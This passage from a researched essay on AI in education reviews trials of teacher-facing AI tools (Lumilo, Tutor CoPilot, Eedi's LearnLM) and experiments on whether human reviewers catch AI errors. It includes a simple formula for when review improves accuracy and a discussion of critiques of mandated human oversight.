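Asking also creates obligations. If Owen tells the platform that he can't get out of bed, the university holds information about his health, and he can reasonably expect somebody to respond. Replying with a link to a time-management video would be worse than never asking. Before it sends the question, the university needs to decide who will read the answers and how soon, how long to keep them, and whether they will affect his risk score. Software can collect the missing fact, but a person has to be answerable for what happens next.

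### Several hypotheses instead of one cause

Before anyone has asked Owen why he is disengaged, the most useful thing software can give his tutor is a short list of possible causes, with the evidence for and against each. A language model can write this list as easily as it can write a single explanation, such as "Owen has lost motivation".

| Possible cause | What fits | What would count against it | What to ask Owen |
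|---|---|---|---|
| The material is too hard | Two missed quizzes; the post may be about one step in an example | High marks on the last quizzes he took | Which topic he last felt sure about |
| He has less time | One login a week instead of five | Long study sessions at his usual hours | Whether his week has changed |
| He is ill or in low mood | A drop in everything at once; the tone of the post | Normal activity in his other courses | How he has been |
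| Something else | Nothing in the log rules it out | | What has changed for him |

The column of evidence against each cause matters most, because people who already have an explanation in mind tend not to look for evidence against it. The tutor can also check this evidence before she writes. If Owen got 95% on the last quiz he took, the material probably isn't too hard, and she can start by asking about his time.

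A list of possible causes takes longer to read than one sentence, and a tutor with 200 students may well look only at the first row. If every student gets the same four rows, she will soon stop reading them. A language model can also produce reasonable-sounding evidence for any hypothesis, so each item should link to the login, mark or post it comes from. The model should not put percentages on the causes unless somebody has collected the real reasons from enough earlier students to check those figures. There is little direct evidence that tutors who get a list make better decisions than tutors who get a single explanation. The case for a list rests mainly on the record fitting several causes and on research into how people handle a first guess.

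Sometimes the record is clear enough to support a single explanation. If Owen had written, "I've started nights at the warehouse and can't keep up," the software should quote him rather than list illness as an equally likely cause. Similarly, a programming student whose code fails because of a missing bracket doesn't need four hypotheses about why it fails. A reader can check both of these explanations against the record, unlike "he has lost motivation".

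## Recommending what a teacher or tutor should do next

A teacher who has some idea why a pupil is stuck still has to decide what to do about it, and in a class of thirty she first has to decide whom to help. Software can point out a pupil and leave the rest to her, suggest what she might say, or write the whole message for her to approve. Trials suggest that pupils can gain from each of these arrangements, but they don't show how much of the gain depends on a person making the final choice.

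### Lumilo: showing the teacher where to look

Many maths classes use tutoring programs that set each pupil problems and give hints and feedback. A teacher walking around such a class can't easily see who is working and who is clicking through hints to reach the answer. Lumilo, a pair of mixed-reality glasses, added icons to the teacher's view of the room to mark pupils who were idle, answering very quickly, misusing or avoiding hints, or trying repeatedly without progress. Holstein, McLaren and Aleven (2019), in *Co-Designing a Real-Time Classroom Orchestration Tool to Support Teacher–AI Complementarity*, describe how they developed the glasses with teachers.

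Kenneth Holstein said in The Hechinger Report's *These glasses give teachers superpowers* that people generally assume the pupils who most need help are the least likely to raise a hand. That was part of the reasoning behind Lumilo, which gave the teacher another way to find those pupils. She still decided whether to go over and what to say. If the software wrongly marked a pupil working on paper as idle, she could find that out in a few seconds, and the mistake did very little harm.

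The developers tested the Lumilo glasses in 2018 with 286 middle-school pupils in 18 classes taught by eight teachers. Some teachers used the full version, some used a reduced version that let them monitor the class without the advanced analytics, and some taught as usual. Pupils learned more with the full version than in either other condition. The results also suggested that the glasses could narrow the gap between pupils who started with different levels of ability.

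Part of the benefit may have come from pupils knowing they were being watched. Tes (2018), a British education magazine, reported that pupils were less likely to try to cheat the program even when their teacher had only the basic data, and quoted the developers' suggestion that pupils worked harder because they knew the teacher could see what they were doing. Pupils in both the full-version and reduced-version groups had a teacher in unusual glasses watching them, so it is harder to attribute the full version's extra gain to being watched, though a teacher who turns up just as a pupil misuses a hint may seem more watchful than one who doesn't.

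The experiment supports letting software direct a teacher's attention, but it didn't test whether software could also choose how the teacher should respond. The glasses were still too heavy to wear for long when The Hechinger Report covered them.

### Tutor CoPilot: suggesting what to say

Tutor CoPilot also suggests wording for the tutor to use. It was built for FEV Tutor, a US company whose tutors taught maths by online chat, and it used GPT-4, now an old model. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how the tool worked and what it achieved.

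When a pupil made a mistake, the tutor could press a button. The software took the lesson topic and the last ten chat messages, replaced the names with placeholders, and asked the model for replies that followed particular teaching strategies, such as giving a hint or simplifying the question. The researchers had based the model's instructions on recordings of experienced teachers thinking aloud about pupils' mistakes. The tool, which only the tutor could see, then showed three suggestions. She could edit one, ask for a new version, pick from seven further strategies, or ignore them all and write her own reply.

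The researchers left the choice of strategy to the tutor partly because, in their earlier work, a model choosing on its own tended to repeat the same few strategies, while experienced teachers used a wider range. They also expected tutors to know things about the pupil and the curriculum that ten messages wouldn't contain.

The trial ran from March to May 2024 in nine schools in a southern US district. The researchers randomly gave some tutors access to the tool, and 783 tutors (388 with access and 395 without) went on to teach the 1,013 pupils in the study, who were in grades 3 to 6. The main outcome was the exit ticket, a short test pupils must pass before moving to the next lesson.

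| Tutors | Passed without the tool | Passed with the tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | 66% | +4 points |
| Lower-rated | 56% | 65% | +9 points |
| Less experienced | 61% | 68% | +7 points |

The benefit was smaller for higher-rated and more experienced tutors. Pupils of lower-rated tutors with the tool did at least as well as pupils of higher-rated tutors without it. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reported the same gains overall and for lower-rated tutors.

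These figures count every session taught by a tutor with access to the tool, even if the tutor never pressed the button. Wang and colleagues estimate that actually using the tool raised the pass rate by 14 points. If access helped only through use, the two estimates imply that tutors used the tool in about 29% of their sessions. So they went without its advice in most sessions, usually because they didn't ask for it.

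It is less clear why the tool helped. Tutors with access were about 10% more likely to ask pupils to explain their thinking, which fits the idea that they were teaching more like experts. But tutors did this in only about 3% of all their messages, so the difference is roughly three messages in a thousand. The tool had no detectable effect on how pupils rated their tutors or on end-of-year maths scores. Most pupils switched between tutors with and without it. The researchers estimate they would need about 16,000 pupils to detect the small gain they expect on the yearly test. One of the lead researchers also worked part-time with FEV Tutor to build the tool into its platform.

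According to J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States*, the model cost $1,419.66 to run for 388 tutors over the two months, or about $20 per tutor per year. FEV Tutor adopted it for all sessions after the trial, but the company was no longer active by January 2025. Other tutoring companies, including the maths platform Eedi, have since adapted the idea.

### Eedi: approving every message

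Eedi's own trial gave the software a larger role. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, reports on 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. LearnLM, a language model that Google adapted for teaching, received the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception, then drafted every message to the pupil. A human tutor had to approve, edit or replace each draft before the pupil saw it.

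The trial ran in May and June 2025. Pupils who got the first question of a unit wrong received either a pre-written hint for that mistake or a chat with a tutor. For each chat, the platform randomly chose between a human tutor working alone and LearnLM with a human supervisor.

| Outcome | Pre-written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with tutor's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
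| Got the original or a similar question right eventually | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row matters most because pupils faced that question without help. There, the supervised model outperformed human tutors by 5.5 points, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The researchers estimated a 93.6% chance that supervised LearnLM was better. This is promising, but a firm conclusion would need a larger trial, preferably independent of the companies that make the product.

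Tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. The most common reason for editing was pace, at 44.3% of edits. LearnLM kept asking pupils to explain themselves after they had the answer and wanted to move on. Another 19.5% of edits changed the tone or persona. One tutor liked to greet pupils she had helped before, which LearnLM couldn't do because it had no record of earlier sessions.

The tutors later reviewed their edits and found no harmful content and only five factual errors, which the researchers report as 0.1% of all drafts. That figure includes only the errors tutors caught, because a draft sent unchanged wouldn't be among the edits. How many errors they missed depends on how well people review AI output. Working quickly may make that review harder, and 82.4% of tutors chose being able to support several pupils at once as LearnLM's most useful feature.

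### When should a tutor step in?

Tutor CoPilot and LearnLM help once a conversation has started. Software could also recommend whom a tutor should visit, and when. The study of video visits to pupils using MATHia, described earlier, gives some evidence on what to recommend. Borchers and colleagues analysed 2,075 hours of practice and found that pupils completed steps at 1.61 times their usual rate during a visit. Visits later in a session coincided with larger increases. Compared with a visit at the start, the model predicted about 8% more from one starting after five minutes and 25% more from one starting after 40.

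Borchers and colleagues recommend at least one early visit to every pupil, followed by several short visits. They argue that longer visits bring diminishing returns. Pupils worked 41% faster than normal during a ten-minute visit and 48% faster during a 20-minute one, so the second ten minutes appear to add only seven percentage points.

That comparison is misleading, because both percentages are averages over the whole visit. For pupils who normally complete three steps a minute, a ten-minute visit adds about 12 steps, so two add about 25, while one 20-minute visit adds about 29. On these figures the long visit is slightly better. The argument for short visits has to rest on pupils' pace afterwards, which picked up more after short visits than after long ones, and on the fairness of reaching two pupils rather than one.

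Tutors chose whom to visit, so these are associations rather than effects of the visits. Nobody has yet tested the recommended schedule in this setting by having software assign visits at random times. Until someone does, a tutor has good reason to treat the schedule as a rule of thumb and to stay longer with a pupil who is badly stuck.

### A model limited to three decisions

In *A Risk-Adaptive and Evidence-Constrained Framework for Generative AI Feedback in Programming Education*, the software makes three limited decisions after a student's program fails: whether to help, which recorded evidence to use, and how much help to give. A student at low risk of continuing to fail gets a prompt to check something, one at medium risk gets a reminder of the concept and one small action, and one at high risk gets a hint about a particular place in the code. The instructions forbid complete solutions.

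This makes the system easier to inspect than one that produces advice in a single step. An instructor can check whether the risk estimate was right separately from whether the hint revealed too much, and can decide how many alerts her staff can handle. But the author tested the framework only on old records of 2,993 failed submissions by 215 students, and no student received the new messages. The study can therefore show whether the software would have picked the right moments to help, but not whether the help would have worked.

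For the first decision, a failure counted as persistent if the student's next two attempts at the task also failed, and as solved if either passed. The records held back for testing contained 222 persistent failures among 555 attempts. The table shows how many of the 222 each method would have found if staff could respond to only a fixed share of attempts.

| Share of attempts with an alert | Neural network using the student's history | Simpler statistical model | Counting failures in a row |
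|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21 | 16 | 20 |
| 10% | 38 | 34 | 47 |
| 20% | 62 | 66 | 75 |
| 50% | 148 | 152 | 129 |

Counting consecutive failures beat both models when staff could respond to 10% or 20% of attempts. At 5%, the neural network found only one more persistent failure than counting did, and both models beat counting when half of all attempts could get an alert. Until someone repeats the comparison elsewhere, a course with few staff might do better with the counting rule, which an instructor can explain in one sentence.

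In the second decision, about evidence, the small language model that wrote the messages often cited code that the software couldn't match to the student's work. The software removed 484 such references, and only 16 of the 544 messages kept an exact quotation. Removing unsupported references is right, but it leaves most students with advice that doesn't point to a line of their own code. The author suggests that instructors review the risk, evidence and level of help at first, and automate selected messages only after checking them locally.

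### Does good support depend on knowing the learner?

Han (2026) argues in *Why teaching resists automation in an AI-inundated era* that teaching mostly can't be divided into separate decisions. Han accepts that a complicated job can have independent parts, but says each part of teaching depends on information from the others. A wrong answer changes how a teacher explains the next topic, and what she knows about a pupil's confidence changes how she words a correction. Feedback that scores well against a rubric can still fail if it reaches a discouraged pupil at the wrong moment.

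Han adds that interest, anxiety and trust are only partly visible and keep changing, so better technology won't let anyone specify them fully in advance. AI can draft materials, find course resources and prepare routine messages for teachers to revise. Teachers themselves should judge the quality of a student's reasoning, decide when to intervene and respond to disengagement, using AI "at most as a supplementary reference".

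Lumilo and Tutor CoPilot fit within that limit, since the teacher decided whether to act on what she saw. Their results are evidence that a supplementary reference can be useful, which Han doesn't dispute. LearnLM is harder to reconcile with the argument. It chose what to ask next and how long to keep probing, which are teaching decisions, and tutors left about three quarters of those choices unchanged. Pupils did at least as well as with a human tutor alone.

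The edits still give Han some support. Tutors mostly intervened because a pupil was losing patience or because they knew something about the pupil, which is the kind of knowledge Han has in mind. But a pupil's impatience often shows in the chat, where a better model might notice it, and a developer could give LearnLM a record of earlier sessions. So the edits show what this system lacked in 2025 but don't establish a permanent limit.

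Tutor CoPilot also casts doubt on whether tutors need to know their pupils well. Pupils met the same tutor less often than the researchers had planned, so many tutors chose between suggestions knowing little about the pupil beyond the current chat. The tool still helped, most of all when the tutor was less experienced. For correcting a particular maths mistake, knowing the subject and asking a good question may matter more than knowing the pupil well.

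That result shouldn't be extended to Owen. His tutor has to decide whether to write to him at all, and what to do if he replies that he is ill. The trials measured exit tickets and the next maths question, which are poor evidence of how support affects a student's confidence or trust over a term. Han's point that motivation is hard to see applies to teachers too, whose ratings of it agree only weakly with what students report. This is a good reason to ask Owen, since a teacher who hasn't asked him may not choose better than software.

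None of these trials compared AI help that a person had chosen or approved with help from the same AI acting alone. Tutor CoPilot's trial used tutors without suggestions as the comparison, and Eedi's used human tutors or fixed hints. We therefore can't tell whether approval improved LearnLM's help, made no difference, or occasionally replaced a good question with a worse one. A trial could answer this by randomly sending some drafts straight to pupils, after a safety screen, and holding others for approval. It should also test pupils without help some weeks later, because *A Risk-Adaptive and Evidence-Constrained Framework* cites work by Bastani and colleagues in high-school maths suggesting that unrestricted AI help can improve performance during practice but lower it when pupils later work without the AI.

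### What waiting for approval costs

Requiring a person's approval can also do harm. If Owen asks a question at eleven at night and the tutor doesn't approve the AI's draft reply until nine the next morning, he loses the evening he set aside for the course. Even short delays matter in live chat. Tutors in the first pilot of Tutor CoPilot complained when suggestions took more than 30 seconds to arrive, and the team had to speed up the tool before the trial.

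Where staff are few, some students may get no help. In the programming study, even the best method missed 147 of the 222 persistent failures when staff could respond to a fifth of attempts. Better predictions would reduce that number, but with only 111 alerts, at least 111 cases would still be missed. The course's records suggest that the odds of persistent failure were about a quarter as high for students who received feedback in ordinary language after a failed attempt as for those who received none, although this estimate comes from a statistical adjustment of 552 attempts and the true effect could be much weaker.

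Eedi's results allow a rough estimate of when human approval is worth requiring. Suppose 100 pupils get a question wrong and the tutors have time to supervise LearnLM for only 60 of them, while the other 40 get a pre-written hint. At the trial's rates, about 82 of the 100 would correct their mistake on the next try. If LearnLM could help all 100 without supervision, more pupils would do so as long as its success rate was above 82%, which is well below the 93% it achieved with supervision.

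There is less room for a drop in quality on the first question of the next unit. The mixed arrangement would get about 62 of the 100 pupils to the right answer, compared with 66 if tutors could supervise everyone. If an unsupervised model scored more than about four points lower than a supervised one, the school would do better to have tutors approve messages for some pupils and give the rest hints. The trial did not measure how LearnLM performed alone, so a school would need to find out how large the drop is. The calculation also leaves out rare but serious mistakes, which an average can hide.

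Sending pre-written hints is also a form of delegation, because a person wrote and checked them in advance and the platform sent them without anyone approving each one. They worked less well than a tutor, but nearly two thirds of pupils who got one corrected their mistake, compared with the one third expected from guessing among the remaining answers. A school could use hints like these as a fallback, so that a pupil whose draft has waited five minutes for the tutor gets a hint in the meantime.

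That wouldn't suit a message asking Owen why he has stopped logging in, because someone has to be ready for his answer. If nobody is free to write to him, the university can tell him where to find help and how long a reply will take. It should also record how long drafts wait and which students never hear from anyone. Borchers and colleagues similarly propose that software track pupils no tutor has visited, and say it may need to guarantee each of them a minimum amount of attention so that tutors don't overlook the quiet ones.

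## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch AI errors

Eedi's tutors changed about a quarter of LearnLM's drafts, but nobody measured whether the changes made the drafts better. Reviewers can correct errors, but they can also replace correct outputs with wrong ones. Whether review improves accuracy depends on how often they do each and how often the system was right to begin with.

Suppose the system is right with probability a. The reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and wrongly overturns a share w of its correct outputs. Her review then changes accuracy by:

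change = (1 − a)c − aw

If a system labels 1,000 forum posts and gets 850 right, its accuracy, a, is 0.85. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the errors fixes 60 of the 150 wrong labels. If she also changes 5% of the correct labels to wrong ones, she adds an average of 42.5 errors, and accuracy rises by 1.75 points. If she wrongly changes 8%, she adds 68 errors, and accuracy falls by 0.8 points. She catches 60 errors in both cases, so you can't tell from the number of errors a reviewer catches whether the review improved accuracy.

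Review raises accuracy only if c/w is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the system's accuracy, c is the share of its wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and w is the share of its right outputs that she makes wrong. If the system is right 85% of the time, she has to be about 5.7 times as likely to correct a wrong output as to spoil a right one, and at 95% she has to be 19 times as likely. A reviewer who improves a mediocre system can therefore make a good one worse, even if she is equally careful with both.

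The formula treats all errors as equally bad. Some universities, however, would much rather phone ten students unnecessarily than overlook one in trouble. They may accept a reviewer who lowers accuracy if most of her mistakes are unnecessary calls. The formula also leaves out the cost of the reviewer's time.

### Tutors and teachers as reviewers

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, measured everything needed for the formula. They collected 216 messages in which tutors on a training exercise praised a student for solving a maths problem. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist decided which messages were effective praise, such as those that credited the student's effort instead of talent. The researchers asked 47 trained tutors and 48 laypeople, recruited online, to judge messages in sets of 20. Participants judged one set without help, and in the others they saw a label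 from GPT-4, sometimes with written reasons, highlighted phrases or both. The researchers chose the messages so that the label was right for 16 out of every 20.

| Reviewer and display | Right when the AI was wrong (c) | Wrong when the AI was right (w) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, no AI | 48.4% | 25.1% | 69.6% |
| Tutors, label only | 34.0% | 20.6% | 70.3% |
| Tutors, label and written reasons | 25.0% | 15.6% | 72.6% |
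| Laypeople, no AI | 46.4% | 22.3% | 71.4% |
| Laypeople, label only | 24.5% | 13.4% | 74.2% |
| Laypeople, label and written reasons | 20.3% | 11.5% | 74.8% |

(In the rows without AI, the first two columns show how people did on the messages that the AI got wrong or right, though they never saw its label.)

The AI alone was right 80% of the time, and every group of reviewers lowered that accuracy. Tutors who saw only the label corrected 34% of the AI's errors and changed 20.6% of its correct labels to wrong ones. By the formula, this lowers accuracy by 9.7 percentage points, to the 70.3% in the table. At those rates, their review would have helped only if the AI had been right less than about 62% of the time.

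Seeing the AI's label also made people worse at judging the messages it had mislabeled, which are the ones a reviewer is supposed to catch. Tutors judged 48% of these messages correctly on their own, but only 34% after seeing the wrong label. Accepting a system's output when it is wrong is called overreliance. Tutors did this less than laypeople but rejected more correct labels. Because correct labels were four times as common as wrong ones, the laypeople were more accurate overall.

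Written reasons made tutors accept the AI's label more often, whether it was right or wrong. This did no harm with a system that was right 80% of the time. If the system had been right only 60% of the time and tutors had reacted in the same way, the reasons would have lowered their accuracy by about half a point. An explanation that only persuades people helps only when the system is already good. Neither the reasons nor the highlighting had a statistically clear effect on accuracy, and both slowed tutors down, from about six seconds per message with the label alone to ten to twelve with an explanation.

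The tutors were 22 years old on average, so the result may not apply to teachers with decades of experience. The two senior tutors also disagreed on some messages before the learning scientist stepped in, so a tutor counted as wrong may have had a defensible view. Participants saw only the message that the model had read, so the experiment tested whether they noticed errors in the reading of a text, but not whether they could catch errors using other knowledge of a student, such as that the student's father is ill.

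A larger experiment tested whether reviewers correct a wrong score differently when they think it comes from AI. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers in Greece identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the score and others that an AI had. They also varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient, and measured how far each teacher's revised mark was from a fair one. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reports that 1,339 teachers took part. It describes one piece of work that had four of its five parts marked correct and was worth eight, but was shown with a score of five. The screen included everything the teachers needed to spot the mistake.

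When a score was too harsh, the remaining gap was 22% larger if the score carried an AI label, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. For lenient scores, the label made no measurable difference, according to *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a training module based on the experiment. So the label hurts students whom the AI has marked down unfairly. This may be because teachers assume that a harsh colleague is in a bad mood but that a harsh machine is being strict, though the experiment alone can't establish this.

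The experiment shows that teachers' willingness to correct a score depends on who they think gave it. Teachers who reliably correct each other's marking may therefore be less reliable at correcting AI scores. Every score in the experiment was wrong, so it can't show how often teachers change correct AI scores to wrong ones, or whether their review does more good than harm overall.

The most encouraging results come from a small pilot on essay marking. Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, had ten trainee teachers and five experienced English teachers mark 50 essays by Chinese secondary students. They first gave their own scores, then saw the AI's score, confidence and explanation, and could revise their scores. The researchers compared the results with existing expert scores using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

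| Marker | Before seeing the AI | After seeing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Experienced teachers | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| AI alone | 0.73 | |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the AI raised the trainees to expert level, because the difference between 0.66 and 0.71 wasn't statistically significant. With only 15 markers, though, a difference had to be large to be significant. The trainees with AI scored lower than the AI alone, so a school that used them as reviewers would have got worse marking than if it had used the AI alone. The experienced teachers did better than the AI, but their improvement could have been due to chance. Everyone marked the essays twice, so some of the gain may have come from a second look.

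These experiments cover praise and marks, where a panel or a rubric can supply a right answer. None had an adviser review an AI's account of why a student had stopped working. A registered trial, *Teacher Biases and AI*, should add to the evidence on marking. It will compare teachers who have no AI, an untrained chatbot, or an assistant that the researchers have set to be either fair or harsh. It will also test whether the AI changes how teachers mark identical work under different students' names.

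### Making reviewers think first

If people accept an AI's wrong answers because they see them too early, making them think before they see the answer might help. The best-known test of this comes from outside education. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) recruited 199 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a similar-tasting substitute. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly in 75% of the photographs.

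Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt the habit of quickly accepting an answer.

| Picking the ingredient | Right overall | Right when the AI was wrong | Accepted the AI's wrong answer |
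|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| One of the three forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The forcing designs cut overreliance from 64% to 48% but hardly changed overall accuracy, so people using them must also have rejected more of the AI's correct answers, about 33% compared with 28%. They still did much worse on the AI's mistakes than people who had no AI. The three designs didn't differ clearly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting.

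Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and those who trusted the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong. The designs helped participants who enjoy mental effort more than those who don't, so at a university they might work best for staff who were already inclined to check.

Reviewers who decide first may still adopt the AI's answer when they are unsure of their own. In another experiment outside education, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people with the lowest confidence in their first answer adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time, compared with 36% for those with the highest confidence. That is sensible if confident people are usually right, but a tutor who is certain that Owen is lazy will also keep her view, even if she is wrong.

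Telling reviewers how confident the AI is could help them decide what to check. In Xiao and colleagues' study, experienced teachers rated the confidence score as the most helpful feature, at 4.8 out of 5. On the essays where the AI was least confident, both groups of markers agreed with the expert scores more closely than did the part of the system designed to reconsider those essays. It would therefore make sense to send these essays to a person and leave the rest to the AI, though the researchers didn't test that arrangement.

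*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), also from outside education, reports that people felt more confident in their own decisions when the AI displayed high certainty, while the type of explanation made no difference. If the displayed certainty doesn't match accuracy well, as with some of the models that labelled pupils' errors, it will reassure reviewers about outputs they should question.

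It is uncertain how far these findings apply to schools. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that many experiments reporting overreliance used online workers who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. Experiments in which experts did their own kind of work found much weaker overreliance or none. A teacher whose pupil will complain about a mistake has more reason to check than an online worker paid $2.50 to look at photographs of meals. However, the Greek teachers were practising professionals doing a familiar job, and the AI label still affected them.

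### When does a person with AI beat both?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks scored on different scales, the paper expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

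People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone, by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). So AI usually improves a person's performance, but the combination often does no better than the AI alone. A company selling a teaching tool can truthfully report only the first result.

The average covers two situations with opposite results. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 when people alone were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study, which used the same design and an AI that was 73% accurate at both. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. The researchers suggest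 that people who know a task well are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

The experiments in education fit this pattern. Chen and colleagues' tutors and Xiao and colleagues' trainees were less accurate than the AI, and their reviews made its results worse. The experienced teachers were about as accurate as the AI and seem to have improved its results. A school that wants review to raise accuracy therefore needs reviewers who are at least close to the system in accuracy, and it needs to test both the reviewers and the system. Nobody can yet run that test for explanations of disengagement, because there is no set of cases where the reasons are known.

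The type of task also mattered. Human-AI combinations lost 0.27 in tasks where people chose between fixed options, such as accepting or rejecting a label. They gained 0.19 in tasks where people created something, though that estimate was compatible with no gain. Rewriting a draft message to Owen is closer to a creation task than approving his risk flag is. Explanations and confidence displays made no clear difference on average.

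Most of those experiments predate current language models, so the same researchers followed up with an automated review. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI, and gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers. The results were similar. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. This time, the benefit to people was larger when the AI explained its output. People with AI did better on both comparisons when they and the AI handled different parts of the task, though the researchers warn that other features of those experiments may be responsible.

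Only 171 of the 1,955 results include the AI working alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence than the first. The AI agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers hand-checked only 30 papers at each stage. Both analyses cover tasks with a measurable score. Individual results vary so widely that neither average predicts what will happen in a particular school.

### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

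Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and government, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. He concludes from experiments like those above that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. If so, the policies don't protect anyone from a bad algorithm, and they make it easier to adopt one, because an agency can answer doubts about accuracy or fairness by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

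The rules also shift blame from the agency that chose the system and the vendor that built it to the reviewer who approved the decision. Suppose a tutor has an hour to review 200 messages, ten of which are wrong. She has 18 seconds for each message. If she catches 40% of the errors, six wrong messages reach students with her approval. When one of them causes harm, the university can say that she should have noticed, even though most people would fail at the task it gave her.

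Green proposes that before agencies deploy an algorithm, they justify using it at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to examine and reject that case. This would put the burden of proof on the institution instead of the reviewer. Green doesn't conclude that agencies should remove the person and let the algorithm decide.

Wisconsin's early-warning system illustrates the complaint. Schools made the final decision about what a red label meant, but the state didn't tell them in its guide that race was an input.

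The premise that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad, however. The bird experiment and the experienced essay markers suggest that reviewers can improve on a system when they know the task well. A reviewer may also stop an outrageous decision that happens too rarely to affect an average. If a university would use the system anyway, removing the reviewer leaves students with the same faults and one less chance that someone will notice them. These objections don't weaken Green's demand for evidence. Schools and universities rarely know c or w for their own reviewers, so they are usually guessing when they cite human review as a safeguard.

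### What a reviewer needs

In 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published a paper on human oversight. *Fostering Human Agency in Age of AI* (Viberg, Poquet and colleagues, 2025) summarises that paper's definition of oversight as actively monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and keeping the ability to intervene. Viberg, Poquet and colleagues also list four conditions from Sterz and colleagues. The person overseeing the system must have the power to change the outcome, know enough to recognise a problem, be in control of her own actions, and want to do the job properly. The tutor who has 18 seconds to approve each message has the power to change the outcome and probably wants to do the job properly, but she has little chance of knowing enough to recognise a problem.

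Enough time for review is the easiest of these to promise and the least studied. Chen and colleagues point out that their participants worked without pressure, and ask whether overloaded teachers would simply follow the AI. No experiment described here varied how busy a teacher was. An institution can still estimate how long the reviews will take before it assigns them. If each judgment takes five minutes, 200 take nearly 17 hours.

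Reviewers can have the option to reject an AI's output without having much real authority to do so. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where researchers discussed a proposal to match people's responsibility to their actual capacity for control. A tutor has less control than the screen suggests if she can accept a draft with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, or if her manager asks why she overrides more often than her colleagues. The report also warns that pressure to save money pushes institutions towards full automation, and calls oversight necessary but not sufficient.

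A reviewer also needs evidence that the system didn't have. In interviews for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), a teacher described a student who had been in hospital and would have failed under an AI-based grade because the analysis didn't include the illness. Another teacher accepted AI marking of longer work only if the request included the full rubric. A rubric gives the reviewer something besides the AI's reasons to check the mark against, which is why teachers found marking easier to delegate than encouragement or emotional support. Eleven of those interviewed ruled out AI for the latter.

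Finally, reviewers need to find out when they were wrong. A tutor who approves a bad message and never hears about it can't learn which errors she misses. Ordinary records give a poor estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches, because errors become rare as systems improve. If a system is right 95% of the time, 200 reviewed outputs contain about ten errors, and a reviewer who catches four of them might have a true catch rate anywhere from 12% to 74%. The institution can get a better estimate by adding outputs whose correct answers it already knows, much as Goulas and colleagues used deliberately wrong scores. Some of the added outputs must be correct so that the institution can measure w, and it must make sure that no planted error reaches a student.

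Training may not be enough to make reviewers catch AI errors. EducationHQ reports that Goulas and colleagues recommend preparing teachers to audit and override AI scores, but *The harsh verdict gets a pass* cites a preprint by Puppart and Aru in which a short course in AI literacy didn't reduce overreliance. Telling people to be more sceptical can also lead them to override more correct outputs as well as catch more errors, and with an accurate system that does more harm than good.

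A person who reviews one output at a time is unlikely to notice some failures. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) tested AI marking on a computer vision exam taken by 570 students. The best set-up differed from human marks by 1.64 points out of 35 on average, compared with 2.61 between two human markers. But when the researchers added a short instruction to be a strict grader, 14 of 17 openly available models were off by eight points or more, or stopped grading. A teacher who sees one low mark may think the student did badly, while someone who compares this week's average with last week's will see at once that the system has changed. Making that comparison is a job for the institution, which supports Green's view that oversight shouldn't rest on individual reviewers alone.

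### Review for accuracy and review for answerability

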